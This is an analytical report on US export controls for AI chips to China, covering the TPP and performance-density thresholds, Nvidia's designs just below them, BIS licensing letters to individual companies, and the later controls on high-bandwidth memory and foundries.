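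If TPP were the only test, a buyer could get around it with smaller chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,700 each add up to 5,100, more than an A100, and none of them comes near 4,800. BIS wanted to prevent what it described as simply buying more of the smaller data center chips, which officials told reporters were "chiplet workarounds". It added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

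A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area, in square millimeters, includes all the chip's logic dies that use "non-planar" transistors, the three-dimensional kind in modern processors. Memory dies and silicon with older, flat transistors do not count, so a designer cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap, old circuits to the chip.

The A100's die measures about 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. The H100's density is about 19.4. If each of the three small chips in the example had an area of 270 square millimeters, its density would be 6.3, higher than the A100's.

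A&O Shearman explained the logic of a density limit in terms of manufacturing. Factories make chips on wafers of a fixed size, so computing power per square millimeter determines a wafer's total computing power, however many chips it is cut into. The limit therefore applies to the quality of the silicon, which stays the same when the silicon is cut into smaller pieces.

BIS combined the two measures in two tiers, 3A090.a and 3A090.b:

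| Clause | TPP | Performance density | Data center chip for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 | Notification, then a license if BIS objects |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 | Notification, then a license if BIS objects |

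The first tier covers the data center chips that BIS considered the most powerful and the greatest security concern. The second covers weaker chips that BIS believed a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. In the press release, BIS said the density threshold was meant to "preempt future workarounds".

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a performance density of 5.92 would have an area of about 811 square millimeters, close to the largest size that factories can print in one piece. The density threshold in 3A090.a.2 therefore sets roughly the same limit on performance per unit of area for small chips as the TPP threshold sets for the largest ones.

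Density doesn't matter for chips with a TPP below 1,600. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,590 have more combined computing power on paper than one H100, but 3A090 covers none of them. BIS needed a floor because a test of density alone would have covered a great many small modern processors, but a buyer can still get around the rule by connecting enough small chips.

At the November briefing, Assistant Secretary of Commerce Thea Kendler acknowledged that the controls limited individual chips, but a buyer could also reach the capabilities that worried BIS by networking many chips together (WTTL, *Thea Kendler discusses the Oct 17th rules*).

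### Gaming chips and the notification exception

Density created a new difficulty. Graphics cards for video games use much the same silicon as AI chips, and each generation is faster. BIS did not want the lower thresholds to cover more and more consumer products over time, so Note 2 to 3A090 excludes any chip that:

- is not designed or marketed for use in data centers, and
- has a TPP below 4,800.

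Officials gave chips for games, phones, laptops and electric vehicles as examples of what they meant to leave alone.

The exclusion depends on a judgment about the product as well as a number. Kendler said BIS generally expected a manufacturer to know whether it had designed or marketed a chip for data centers, but that a chip's technical characteristics might show it was designed for them even if its maker was not marketing it that way. Companies that were unsure could ask BIS to classify the chip. BIS was evidently not satisfied with the wording, because the same rule asked the public how to define these chips more precisely.

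The rule also created a license exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for data center chips in the 3A090.b tier and for chips for other uses with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An administration official called the chips just below the main threshold "gray-zone" chips and said the aim was to deal with them faster than a license application would allow.

To use the exception for China, an exporter must notify BIS before the first shipment and, unless it is sending commercial samples, have a written purchase order. BIS and the other export control agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the case. If they do not object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and may ship; otherwise, it must apply for a license. The exception is not available for military end uses or military buyers. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 license applications from the rule's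 other changes.

Under the exception, officials could object to the sale of a chip just below the threshold without changing the threshold itself. A chipmaker that designed a product with a TPP of 4,700 for Chinese data centers could no longer be sure of selling it. In principle, this is a good way to deter companies from designing chips to fit just under a limit. But BIS also published the lower limit of the range in which it could object, so companies could design chips to fit just under that instead.

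### The H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090 D

By the time the rule took effect in November 2023, Nvidia was preparing three new data center chips for China. TweakTown identified them as the H20, L20 and L2, and reported that Nvidia had planned to launch the H20 on November 16 but had delayed it by months. BIS's press release gave that same date for the new rule to take effect. All three chips fell just below the gray zone.

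| Chip | TPP | Performance density | The line it misses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | About 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 in 3A090.b.1 | 1.3 percent |
| L20 | 1,912 | About 3.1 | Density of 3.2 in 3A090.b.2 | About 2 percent |
| L2 | 1,544 | About 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 in 3A090.b.2 | 3.5 percent |
| RTX 4090 D | About 4,700 | About 7.7 | TPP of 4,800 in Note 2 | About 2 percent |

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. That is far below the 4,800 required for 3A090.a.1 and 32 points too low for 3A090.b.1. The H20 has enough TPP for 3A090.a.2 and 3A090.b.2, but its density is too low for either. It is about half the 5.92 required for 3A090.a.2 and below the 3.2 required for 3A090.b.2.

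Nvidia gave the H20 that density by using a die as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimeters, and disabling most of its computing power. The whole die counts toward the applicable area whether or not its circuits work, so each part that Nvidia disabled lowered the density along with the TPP. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s, and so nearly seven times as much silicon, to match the TPP of one H100. The density test could not stop a buyer from combining weaker chips, but it made doing so much more wasteful, as BIS intended.

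The L20's TPP of 1,912 is high enough for 3A090.b.2, but its density of about 3.14 is just below the range the rule covers. Another 40 points of TPP on the same die would have raised its density enough to be covered. The L2, a smaller chip, has a density well inside that range but falls outside 3A090.b.2 because its TPP is 56 points below the floor.

Nvidia clearly designed these chips with the formula in mind. One chip this close to a threshold might be a coincidence, but each of these is within 4 percent of a threshold that would have required at least a notification, and they approach those thresholds from different directions.

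Nvidia sold the RTX 4090 as a card for video games, not data centers. Its TPP of about 5,285 was too high for Note 2 to exempt it, so it fell under 3A090.a.1. Exporters could still send it to China under the notification exception. BIS said it wanted notifications for a small number of high-end gaming chips to see where they were going and prevent their misuse.

In December 2023, HotHardware's *US Issues Apparent Warning To NVIDIA Over Redesigned Chip Shipments To China* reported rumors of a slower RTX 4090 for China, and at the end of that month Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 D. It had about 11 percent fewer active processing cores than the original, which reduced its TPP to about 4,700. Note 2 therefore excluded it from 3A090, so exporting it did not require even a notification.

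If Nvidia had marketed the same card for data centers, its density of about 7.7 would have put it under 3A090.a.2, with a presumption of denial. Yet a Chinese company can install a gaming card in a server however it is marketed. The distinction between gaming and data center cards does have some basis in hardware, because gaming cards lack NVLink and have less memory than the leading data center chips, which makes them less convenient for large clusters.

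### What the formula left out

TPP and density describe how fast a single chip can calculate and how much silicon it uses, regardless of how many chips the buyer has. In reply to a comment, BIS confirmed that 3A090 and 4A090, the entry for computers, are based on the performance of a single chip. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, more than an H100's, but 4A090 does not cover it because none of its chips falls under 3A090.

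As a partial backstop, exporters have needed a license since 2022 for many items if they know the items are for a "supercomputer" in China. BIS defines this as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit calculations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 can perform 44 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, so about 4,500 of them would reach the 32-bit threshold. But the requirement applies only if the exporter knows about the project, and a commenter warned that an operator could quietly expand a smaller system later. In 2023 BIS asked whether ordinary commercial data centers would increasingly meet the definition.

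The formula also no longer included the transfer rate. Nvidia had cut this rate to 400 GB/s to sell the A800 and H800, but had no reason to keep it low once BIS removed the condition. The H20's NVLink connections carry 900 GB/s, as much as the H100's. BIS had closed the gap that the A800 used, but the change also allowed Nvidia's next chip for China to work better in clusters.

The most important omission was memory bandwidth. The 2022 rule expressly left out traffic to memory, and the 2023 rule had no test for it either. The H20 has 15 percent of the standard H100's TPP, but it has about 20 percent more memory bandwidth (about 4,000 GB/s compared with about 3,350) and more memory (96 gigabytes compared with 80).

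To see why this matters, consider how a language model writes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all of the weights the model uses. It does very little with each weight, roughly one multiplication and one addition, before moving on to the next. For a single user, the reading usually takes far longer than the arithmetic, so the highest possible speed is about:

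tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read the weights about 48 times a second (3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB), so it can write at most 48 tokens a second. The H20 can write up to 57 (4,000 ÷ 70). At that rate the H20 performs about 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3 percent of its 8-bit maximum of 296 trillion, so the computing power that Nvidia removed to satisfy the formula would have been idle anyway.

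In training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Arithmetic then takes up most of the time, and an H20 needs nearly seven times as long as an H100 for the same work. TPP is therefore a reasonable measure of a chip's value for this kind of training.

The contrast is less sharp for a company that serves many people at once, because the chip can then also use each weight for several users. In the same example, the H20's arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100's at almost 300, so a busy service can get much more out of an H100. Long conversations make memory matter more again, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. Running a model can also be part of training it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem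 and is then trained to favor the successful ones, and writing the attempts can be a large part of the work.

BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds with training in mind. It introduced the new parameters under a heading about chips for AI training, and said they were needed to cover chips that the 2022 test had missed but that were still useful for training advanced AI. But the same rule also warned that China wanted advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models and that models could speed up military decisions, which would require running the models as well as training them.

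BIS also knew that fast memory was a mark of an AI chip. The rule gave chip factories a list of warning signs that an order might need a license, including a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A memory threshold need not have affected consumer products much. The RTX 4090's memory bandwidth is about 1,000 GB/s and the L20's is lower, so BIS could have set the threshold anywhere between the RTX 4090 and the H20. BIS eventually restricted the H20 by letter in April 2025.

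### Raimondo's warning and Nvidia's answer

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, presented the 2023 rewrite as a way to control access to computing power and told reporters that the government did not want to be more restrictive than necessary. Elizabeth Rosenberg of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told Export Compliance Daily that the rules showed a better understanding of how to prevent "legal circumvention". Nvidia's A800 fits that description because it complied with the 2022 rule but defeated its purpose.

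Raimondo took a harder line at a defense conference in California in December 2023, when Nvidia's next designs for China had already been reported. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Fortune (2023) also quoted her telling the chip executives in the audience that protecting national security mattered more than short-term revenue. According to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*, she promised to deny China America's "most cutting-edge technology".

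Nvidia replied two days later in a statement to Tom's Hardware, quoted in *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023). It said it was in contact with the government and, "following the government's clear guidelines", was working on compliant data center products for customers worldwide. A year earlier, it had made the same argument about the A800, that its chips met the government's published test.

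Nvidia had the stronger legal argument. The license requirement in 3A090 depends on a chip's specifications and whether it is for data centers, not on why an engineer chose those specifications. Raimondo conceded that the existing rule allowed the chips Nvidia had already sold when she threatened to change the rule again rather than punish the company. Nvidia also had good reason to want a precise test, because it has to commit large sums to a chip long before the first sale.

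Raimondo also had a point about policy. The H20 was useful to Chinese AI developers because the formula did not measure what the chip did best. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* quoted her as saying that the government had to reach a point with industry where it could state its national security goal. In other words, she wanted companies to respect the aim of the rule as well as its numbers.

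The notification exception came closest to this in the 2023 rule, because it let officials judge chips that the fixed thresholds did not settle. But it applied only to chips that met a published threshold in 3A090. Nvidia's three data center designs and the RTX 4090 D did not, so 3A090 did not require Nvidia to give BIS 25 days' notice before selling them in China.

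## Letters that impose thresholds on single companies

BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025 without changing 3A090. It sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license to sell the H20 to China, although the published thresholds did not cover the chip. BIS had sent similar letters to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022, six weeks before the first chip rule. In October 2023, it used the same power to bring part of a new rule into force early.

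### How a letter binds a company

Part 744 of the EAR covers dangerous buyers and uses. Several of its sections require a license when an exporter knows that a shipment is for, for example, a missile program or a Chinese military user. These sections also contain the "is informed" provisions that authorize the letters (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008).

Section 744.21, which covers military end uses, is one such provision. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inform a company "individually by specific notice" that certain exports of any item need a license because of an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion. The company then needs the license even if it is sure that its customer is harmless. BIS chooses how to describe those exports, so it can use this control on end uses to set a performance threshold for chips.

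Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give this notice. It may be given orally, but the Bureau of Industry and Security must confirm it in writing within two working days. The requirement binds the company as soon as it receives the notice. Under the older provisions on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, the Bureau has required companies to halt even goods already in transit. A deputy assistant secretary also signed the January 2026 chip rule, but that rule first went through White House review, which a letter to one company does not need.

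BIS does not publish the letters. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted that the agency had used them increasingly often in recent years. The public usually learns of a letter when a listed company decides to warn its shareholders. Nvidia and AMD both disclosed their April 2025 restrictions under the heading "Other Events", which companies use for news that no other heading requires them to report. A privately owned chip designer has no such reason to disclose a letter, so nobody outside BIS can count them.

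### The letters of 2022 and 2023

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, "effective immediately", to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia, according to the filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The sales forecast Nvidia had given investors two days earlier for the next quarter included about $400 million of sales to China that the requirement might affect. RTTNews' *U.S. Imposes New License Requirement For Future Export Of Some Chips* (2022) reported that the government said it was concerned about military use in the two countries. AMD said it had received a similar requirement that would stop exports of its MI250 chip to China.

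The letter to Nvidia set a threshold as well as listing products. According to Converge Digest, it also covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip transfer rate both reached levels roughly equivalent to the A100's. BIS published the same two conditions on October 7. Nvidia, the company with the most to gain by designing around the threshold, therefore knew roughly where it would be six weeks before the public did. In November, Nvidia confirmed the A800, whose transfer rate was below the threshold. It has not said whether the letter gave it a head start.

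BIS corrected part of the letter quickly. By September 1, Nvidia had reported that the government had authorized the exports it needed to finish developing the H100 and had allowed the company to fill orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year. By contrast, companies that found mistakes in the October 2022 rule waited a year for BIS to answer their comments.

The public record of this episode is poor, even though the letter made headlines. Global Trade Alert's *Government restricts the export of NVIDIA chips to China and Russia*, an entry in a database that trade researchers use, dates Nvidia's announcement of the requirement to August 26. The government informed Nvidia that day, but the company didn't tell the public until August 31.

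In July 2023 the government extended the license requirement for some A100 and H100 products to "certain customers and other regions", including some countries in the Middle East, according to Nvidia's quarterly report of May 2026. Nvidia did not name the customers or the countries. In October 2023 BIS published a license requirement for many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

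The October 2023 letter changed only the date on which a threshold took effect. BIS had released its rewritten thresholds on October 17 and given the industry until November 16 or 17 to prepare for most of them. On October 23 the government informed Nvidia, the largest seller, that the requirement for data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more applied to it immediately. Nvidia disclosed this the next day and listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as the products affected. BIS had an obvious reason to act early, since the published date gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. Nvidia said it expected no meaningful effect on its results in the near term, because customers elsewhere wanted the chips.

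The history of the export controls in Nvidia's May 2026 report mentions the rule under October 2023 but not the letter. A reader relying on that history would conclude that Nvidia had the full month.

### The April 2025 letters

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China and other D:5 countries, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), officials said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 they added that it would last for "the indefinite future", and Nvidia told investors the next day.

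The law firm HSF Kramer identified the letter's legal basis as section 744.23(b), the "is informed" paragraph of the supercomputer control that BIS created in October 2022. That control normally applies only when the exporter knows that its chips are for a supercomputer. BIS used the letter to apply it to every H20 bound for China.

On April 15, AMD (2025) disclosed a matching license requirement for its MI308 and said it expected to apply for licenses. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department confirmed restrictions on both chips and their equivalents.

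Neither company gave the criteria in figures. Those came out through Intel, which told its Chinese clients what would now need a license. The Financial Times reported the message, and The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* carried a summary. A chip needed a license if it reached any one of these:

- total memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s
- input/output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s, meaning traffic to other chips and devices
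- a total of 1,700 GB/s for the two together

The H20's memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s is nearly three times the memory bandwidth limit, so its 900 GB/s NVLink rate made little difference to whether it was covered. The L20 and the RTX 4090 D, with memory bandwidth of roughly 1,000 GB/s or less, stay below all three limits.

The combined limit prevents designers from simply keeping each bandwidth just below its separate limit. A chip with 1,300 GB/s to memory and 1,000 GB/s to other chips would pass the separate tests, but its total of 2,300 GB/s would far exceed the combined limit. A designer who wants almost 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth has only about 300 GB/s left for everything else. The 2025 criteria cover a chip that reaches any one of their limits, whereas the 2022 test covered only chips that reached both of its limits.

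The letters were expensive because chipmakers order parts long before they sell the finished chips. Nvidia reports lead times of more than 12 months for some supplies, and it cannot cancel many of its orders. Nvidia made the H20 for China, and AMD made the MI308 for China, so neither company could easily sell its stock elsewhere.

| | Nvidia (H20) | AMD (MI308) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge expected in April 2025 | Up to about $5.5 billion | Up to about $800 million |
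| Charge booked | $4.5 billion | About $800 million |
| Company revenue in the quarter of the charge | $44.1 billion | $7.7 billion |

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement stopped sales (Nvidia, 2025), and HSF Kramer put the value of the chips it could not ship at another $2.5 billion. Nvidia's and AMD's charges were each about a tenth of the company's sales for one quarter. But AMD had thinner profits, and the charge left it with an operating loss of $134 million (AMD, 2025).

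### How the H20 came back

In mid-July 2025, US officials said they would lift the controls on the H20 as part of an agreement in trade talks with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Some policy experts quoted by S&P Global saw this as an exchange for Chinese exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, then said the government would not automatically approve every H20 sale, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Still Planning to Deny China 'Highest-End' Chip Tech* (2025).

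The government legally kept the license requirement in place and, from August, granted licenses for certain H20 products to certain Chinese customers. Officials also said they expected a share of the revenue, but they never put this into a regulation. In about four months, the H20 had gone from export without a license to a license requirement and then to approved sales, without any change to the published thresholds.

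A group of former officials from both parties, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, wrote that the April decision "was the right one". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department for a briefing on its licensing decisions, the expected volumes and its assessment of the risks, according to Tom's Hardware. He had to ask because there was no new rule with a preamble that might have explained the reversal. If the chip was too dangerous for Chinese supercomputers in April, officials should have explained what, other than a trade deal, had changed by July.

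Nvidia's H20 sales in China did not recover after the licenses were granted. S&P Global reported that Nvidia told Chinese customers it had few H20s left and could not quickly book more factory capacity in Taiwan. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities questioned whether the chip had hidden vulnerabilities and discouraged companies from buying it. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia shipped no data center chips of the H20's generation to China.

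### Fast letters and slow decisions

A letter is the fastest tool BIS has. It needs no Federal Register notice, and buyers get no warning that would let them stockpile. It can also be narrow, as when the October 2023 letter changed only a date.

The H20 case shows that these letters remove little of the delay. In December 2023 Raimondo promised to control redesigned chips "the very next day". BIS could have written to Nvidia about the H20 that week, but it did so sixteen months later, under a different administration, after Nvidia had sold billions of dollars' worth of the chips. BIS was slow because the government had not made up its mind, and a faster procedure would not have helped.

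The one real advantage of keeping a limit secret is that other companies can't design chips to fit it. That advantage is small here because the government disclosed the limit to Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the American companies most able to design such chips.

Everyone else had to infer the thresholds from incomplete and conflicting reports. Nvidia described its letter as covering the H20 and any chip that achieves the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them, which suggests a memory limit near 4,000 GB/s. Intel's clients heard that the limit was 1,400 GB/s. Nvidia may have summarized its letter loosely, or the companies may have received different limits. A startup with a 2,000 GB/s chip could not tell from these reports whether BIS would object to it. If the startup had no letter and no knowledge of a forbidden use, it could ship the chip without a license, while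 Intel could not. Allied governments cannot match a control whose text they have not seen, though Washington may well show it to them privately.

BIS seems to have treated the three large chipmakers alike in April 2025, when all three came under similar restrictions within about a week. Whether it treated rivals alike the year before is less clear. Fortune (2024) reported that AMD had designed a weaker chip for China to satisfy the rules, and that officials told it the chip was still too powerful to sell without a license. Nvidia needed no license for the H20 at that point. AMD's chip may have exceeded a published threshold, but without its specifications or the government's reasons, an outsider cannot tell whether that was the reason or whether AMD was treated more harshly.

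A letter can also leave its recipient better informed than its competitors. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies to another section of the EAR. According to a client note on Mondaq, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS answered them a year later, in guidance issued in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Nvidia said the guidance did not affect it because BIS had already informed it of the requirement by letter. AMD did not respond to the same question. One anonymous source in the supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the gap, though a single source is thin evidence for the scale.

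Nvidia complains that the controls affect it disproportionately and help competitors whose chips they do not cover. It has an interest in saying so, and because it is the largest seller, any effective control would affect it most. The letters make the complaint difficult to check.

### Which criteria reached the published rules

BIS soon replaced the August 2022 letters with a published rule, and the October 2023 letter effectively expired when the corresponding rule took effect. But nearly twenty months after BIS set the April 2025 bandwidth criteria, it has not added them to 3A090 or any other published license requirement.

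In the January 2026 rule on the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined "total DRAM bandwidth" as all traffic between a chip and its working memory, and "interconnect bandwidth" as traffic in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except to other chips in the same package. These terms are close to those Intel reportedly used with its clients, but BIS applied the definitions only to the review of license applications. Total DRAM bandwidth is one factor in whether an application qualifies for case-by-case review. The applicant must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no limit on it. BIS did not mention the letters, the H20 or the reported figures of 1,400, 1,100 and 1,700.

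According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on data centers applies to chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090. The H20 falls under neither entry. A company that wants to know whether its chip has too much memory bandwidth to export to China still has to ask BIS or rely on a newspaper's report of what Intel told its customers.

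## Thresholds for memory and for chip factories

In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. According to press reports, the die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, later cited government sources who put the number of dies at more than two million.

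TSMC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The thresholds in 3A090 determined which chips needed a license, but TSMC largely had to rely on its customers to say how fast their chips were, and a customer working for Huawei had a strong incentive to lie.

BIS first responded with a letter ordering TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, Reuters reported in November 2024. In January 2025, BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore, including Sophgo. That month it also issued a rule for foundries in general, with new thresholds that a factory can check for itself. BIS had already restricted the memory that Huawei needed to turn its dies into working AI processors.

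### The memory control

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies and usually sits beside the processor in the same package. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added HBM to the chip entry as 3A090.c and required a license for Macau and the D:5 countries.

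The control applies to memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, as PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* (2025) summarizes it. The formula is:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the memory package or stack

A stack of HBM3, the memory generation used in the H100, moves about 819 GB/s and covers about 110 square millimeters, for a density of about 7.4 GB/s per square millimeter. A GDDR6 chip, common on graphics cards, moves about 64 GB/s and covers about 168 square millimeters, for a density of about 0.4. Few products fall between these figures, so the threshold of 2 separates the two kinds of memory. A memory maker would find it hard to design a product just below the threshold that was still useful for training large models.

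The control doesn't cover HBM packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Between December 2024 and April 2025, Nvidia could therefore sell the H20, including its HBM, to China without a license, while Samsung needed a license to sell the same kind of memory there separately. This difference makes sense if the aim was to stop Huawei from building its own processors.

Chinese companies also expected the control, even though there was no proposed rule to warn them. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and others were already stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected restrictions.

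To keep China from making HBM itself, BIS also restricts equipment for factories that produce advanced memory. It had long defined such memory by an "18 nanometer half-pitch", a measure of how closely the circuits are packed. In December 2024 it changed the definition to a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. About six weeks later, BIS acknowledged that it had taken these figures from a theoretical model in an industry roadmap, and that real memory of this generation has larger cells and lower density. The definition had missed some of the factories BIS wanted to cover. BIS raised the cell size limit to 0.0026 square micrometers, lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, and added another test, more than 3,000 "through-silicon vias" per die. These vertical connections run through a stack of HBM,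 so BIS can use the test to identify a die meant for stacking even if its memory cells are relatively old-fashioned.

### Why BIS turned to transistor counts

In 2023 BIS told foundries to be wary of orders for products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. By January 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the warning didn't cover, could also exceed the 3A090 thresholds.

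A foundry also may not see the finished product, because another company often packages the dies and can combine several modest ones into a powerful processor. BIS wrote that contracts could forbid a foundry from analyzing its customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to determine from the file.

BIS therefore uses the manufacturing process and the transistor count as proxies for computing power, because manufacturers can verify them and they are harder to lie about. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packaging company.

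### The presumption and how to rebut it

The January 2025 rule applies to foundries and to companies that package and test chips for others. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* gives the official terms for them, "front-end fabricators" and "OSAT" (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) companies.

A company starts with the manufacturing process. If it made a logic chip, meaning one that processes data rather than storing it, with a process of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer, or with non-planar transistors, the rule presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a. It also presumes that the chip is for data centers, so the exclusion for gaming and other consumer chips doesn't help. The company must then get a license wherever 3A090.a requires one, unless someone the government trusts vouches for the chip:

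| Who vouches | What they attest | Conditions in the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | The chip's TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a | The designer is on a BIS list, or meets criteria based mainly on its location and ownership |
| The foundry | The package's transistor count is below the limit | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries |
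| An approved packaging company | The package's transistor count is below the limit | The packaging company is on a BIS list and packages the chip |

Foundries can no longer rely on an ordinary customer's word. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla, and 24 packaging companies, including TSMC. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join either list, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

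"Authorized" designers are companies that BIS considers low-risk but has not individually approved. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries, most of which belong to international export control groups, and they cannot have a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. Each must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry sends to BIS every quarter along with the products and quantities it sold. The foundry must complete a vetting form that covers, for example, whether anyone seems to be overpaying or has listed a freight company as the final destination.

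BIS estimated that the rule would produce 375 more license applications a year and 1,704 other submissions. It expected those other submissions to add 385 hours of work in total, or less than 14 minutes each, which seems low for paperwork meant to expose shell companies.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval to keep it, and could then have kept it for only 180 days. Less than a week before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. BIS said applicants and its staff needed more time, and it expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

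### Counting transistors

The rule lets a company estimate a die's transistor count without seeing the design:

approximated transistor count = transistors per square millimeter × die area

The estimated transistor count is the die's area multiplied by the most transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter. If a process can fit 100 million, a die of 250 square millimeters has an estimated count of 25 billion, which is below the basic limit of 30 billion. A die of 350 square millimeters has an estimated count of 35 billion, which exceeds it. Because no real design fills every part of the die so tightly, the Bureau of Industry and Security concedes that the estimate may be "significantly higher than the true transistor count".

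That error is on the safe side, because a die that passes on this estimate certainly has fewer transistors than the limit. If a die narrowly fails, the company may instead use standard software to count the transistors in the design file. But BIS says some contracts prevent foundries from analyzing that file.

The limit applies to the whole package, so a customer can't pass the test by having the foundry make several small dies and then combining them in one package.

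### Limits that rise on a schedule

The TPP thresholds stay the same until BIS rewrites them. The transistor limit changes on dates that BIS set in advance, although the increases apply only to packages without HBM:

| When the export is completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No increase specified |
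| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The Federal Register text sets the limit at 35 billion transistors for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter", but doesn't mention 2028. Read literally, the limit rises to 35 billion in January 2027, returns to 30 billion in January 2028, and rises to 40 billion in 2029. BIS surely meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028, but a foundry planning production for that year has only the text to rely on.

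Another paragraph of the note contains a worse mistake. Foundries are meant to presume that chips above the limit fall under 3A090.a, as the rule's preamble explains. But the entry as BIS reprinted it in February 2025, in a correction to its license table, has "below" instead of "above". Foundries can work out the intended meaning from the rest of the note.

The schedule is still a useful idea. Ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation, so a fixed limit would cover more of them every year. Designers also need to know the limit years ahead, and a published schedule lets them do so without new rulemaking. It also reveals future limits to people trying to evade the control, but BIS reduced that risk by keeping the limit for packages with HBM at 30 billion transistors.

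The increases may be too small for their purpose. The transistor count of Apple's basic laptop chip rose 75 percent between 2020 and 2024, from 16 billion to 28 billion, whereas the limit rises by a third between 2025 and 2029. Apple is an approved designer and doesn't depend on the limit, but a less established company with a similar chip might.

### The November 2026 narrowing

Under the 2025 rule, a chip's designer didn't matter if the foundry or an approved packaging company could attest to a low transistor count. Even a Chinese designer could have a chip with 20 billion transistors made in Taiwan. In November 2026, as part of its rule on remote access to data centers, the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced these options for designers in places where advanced chips need a license. The change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, according to Morrison Foerster.

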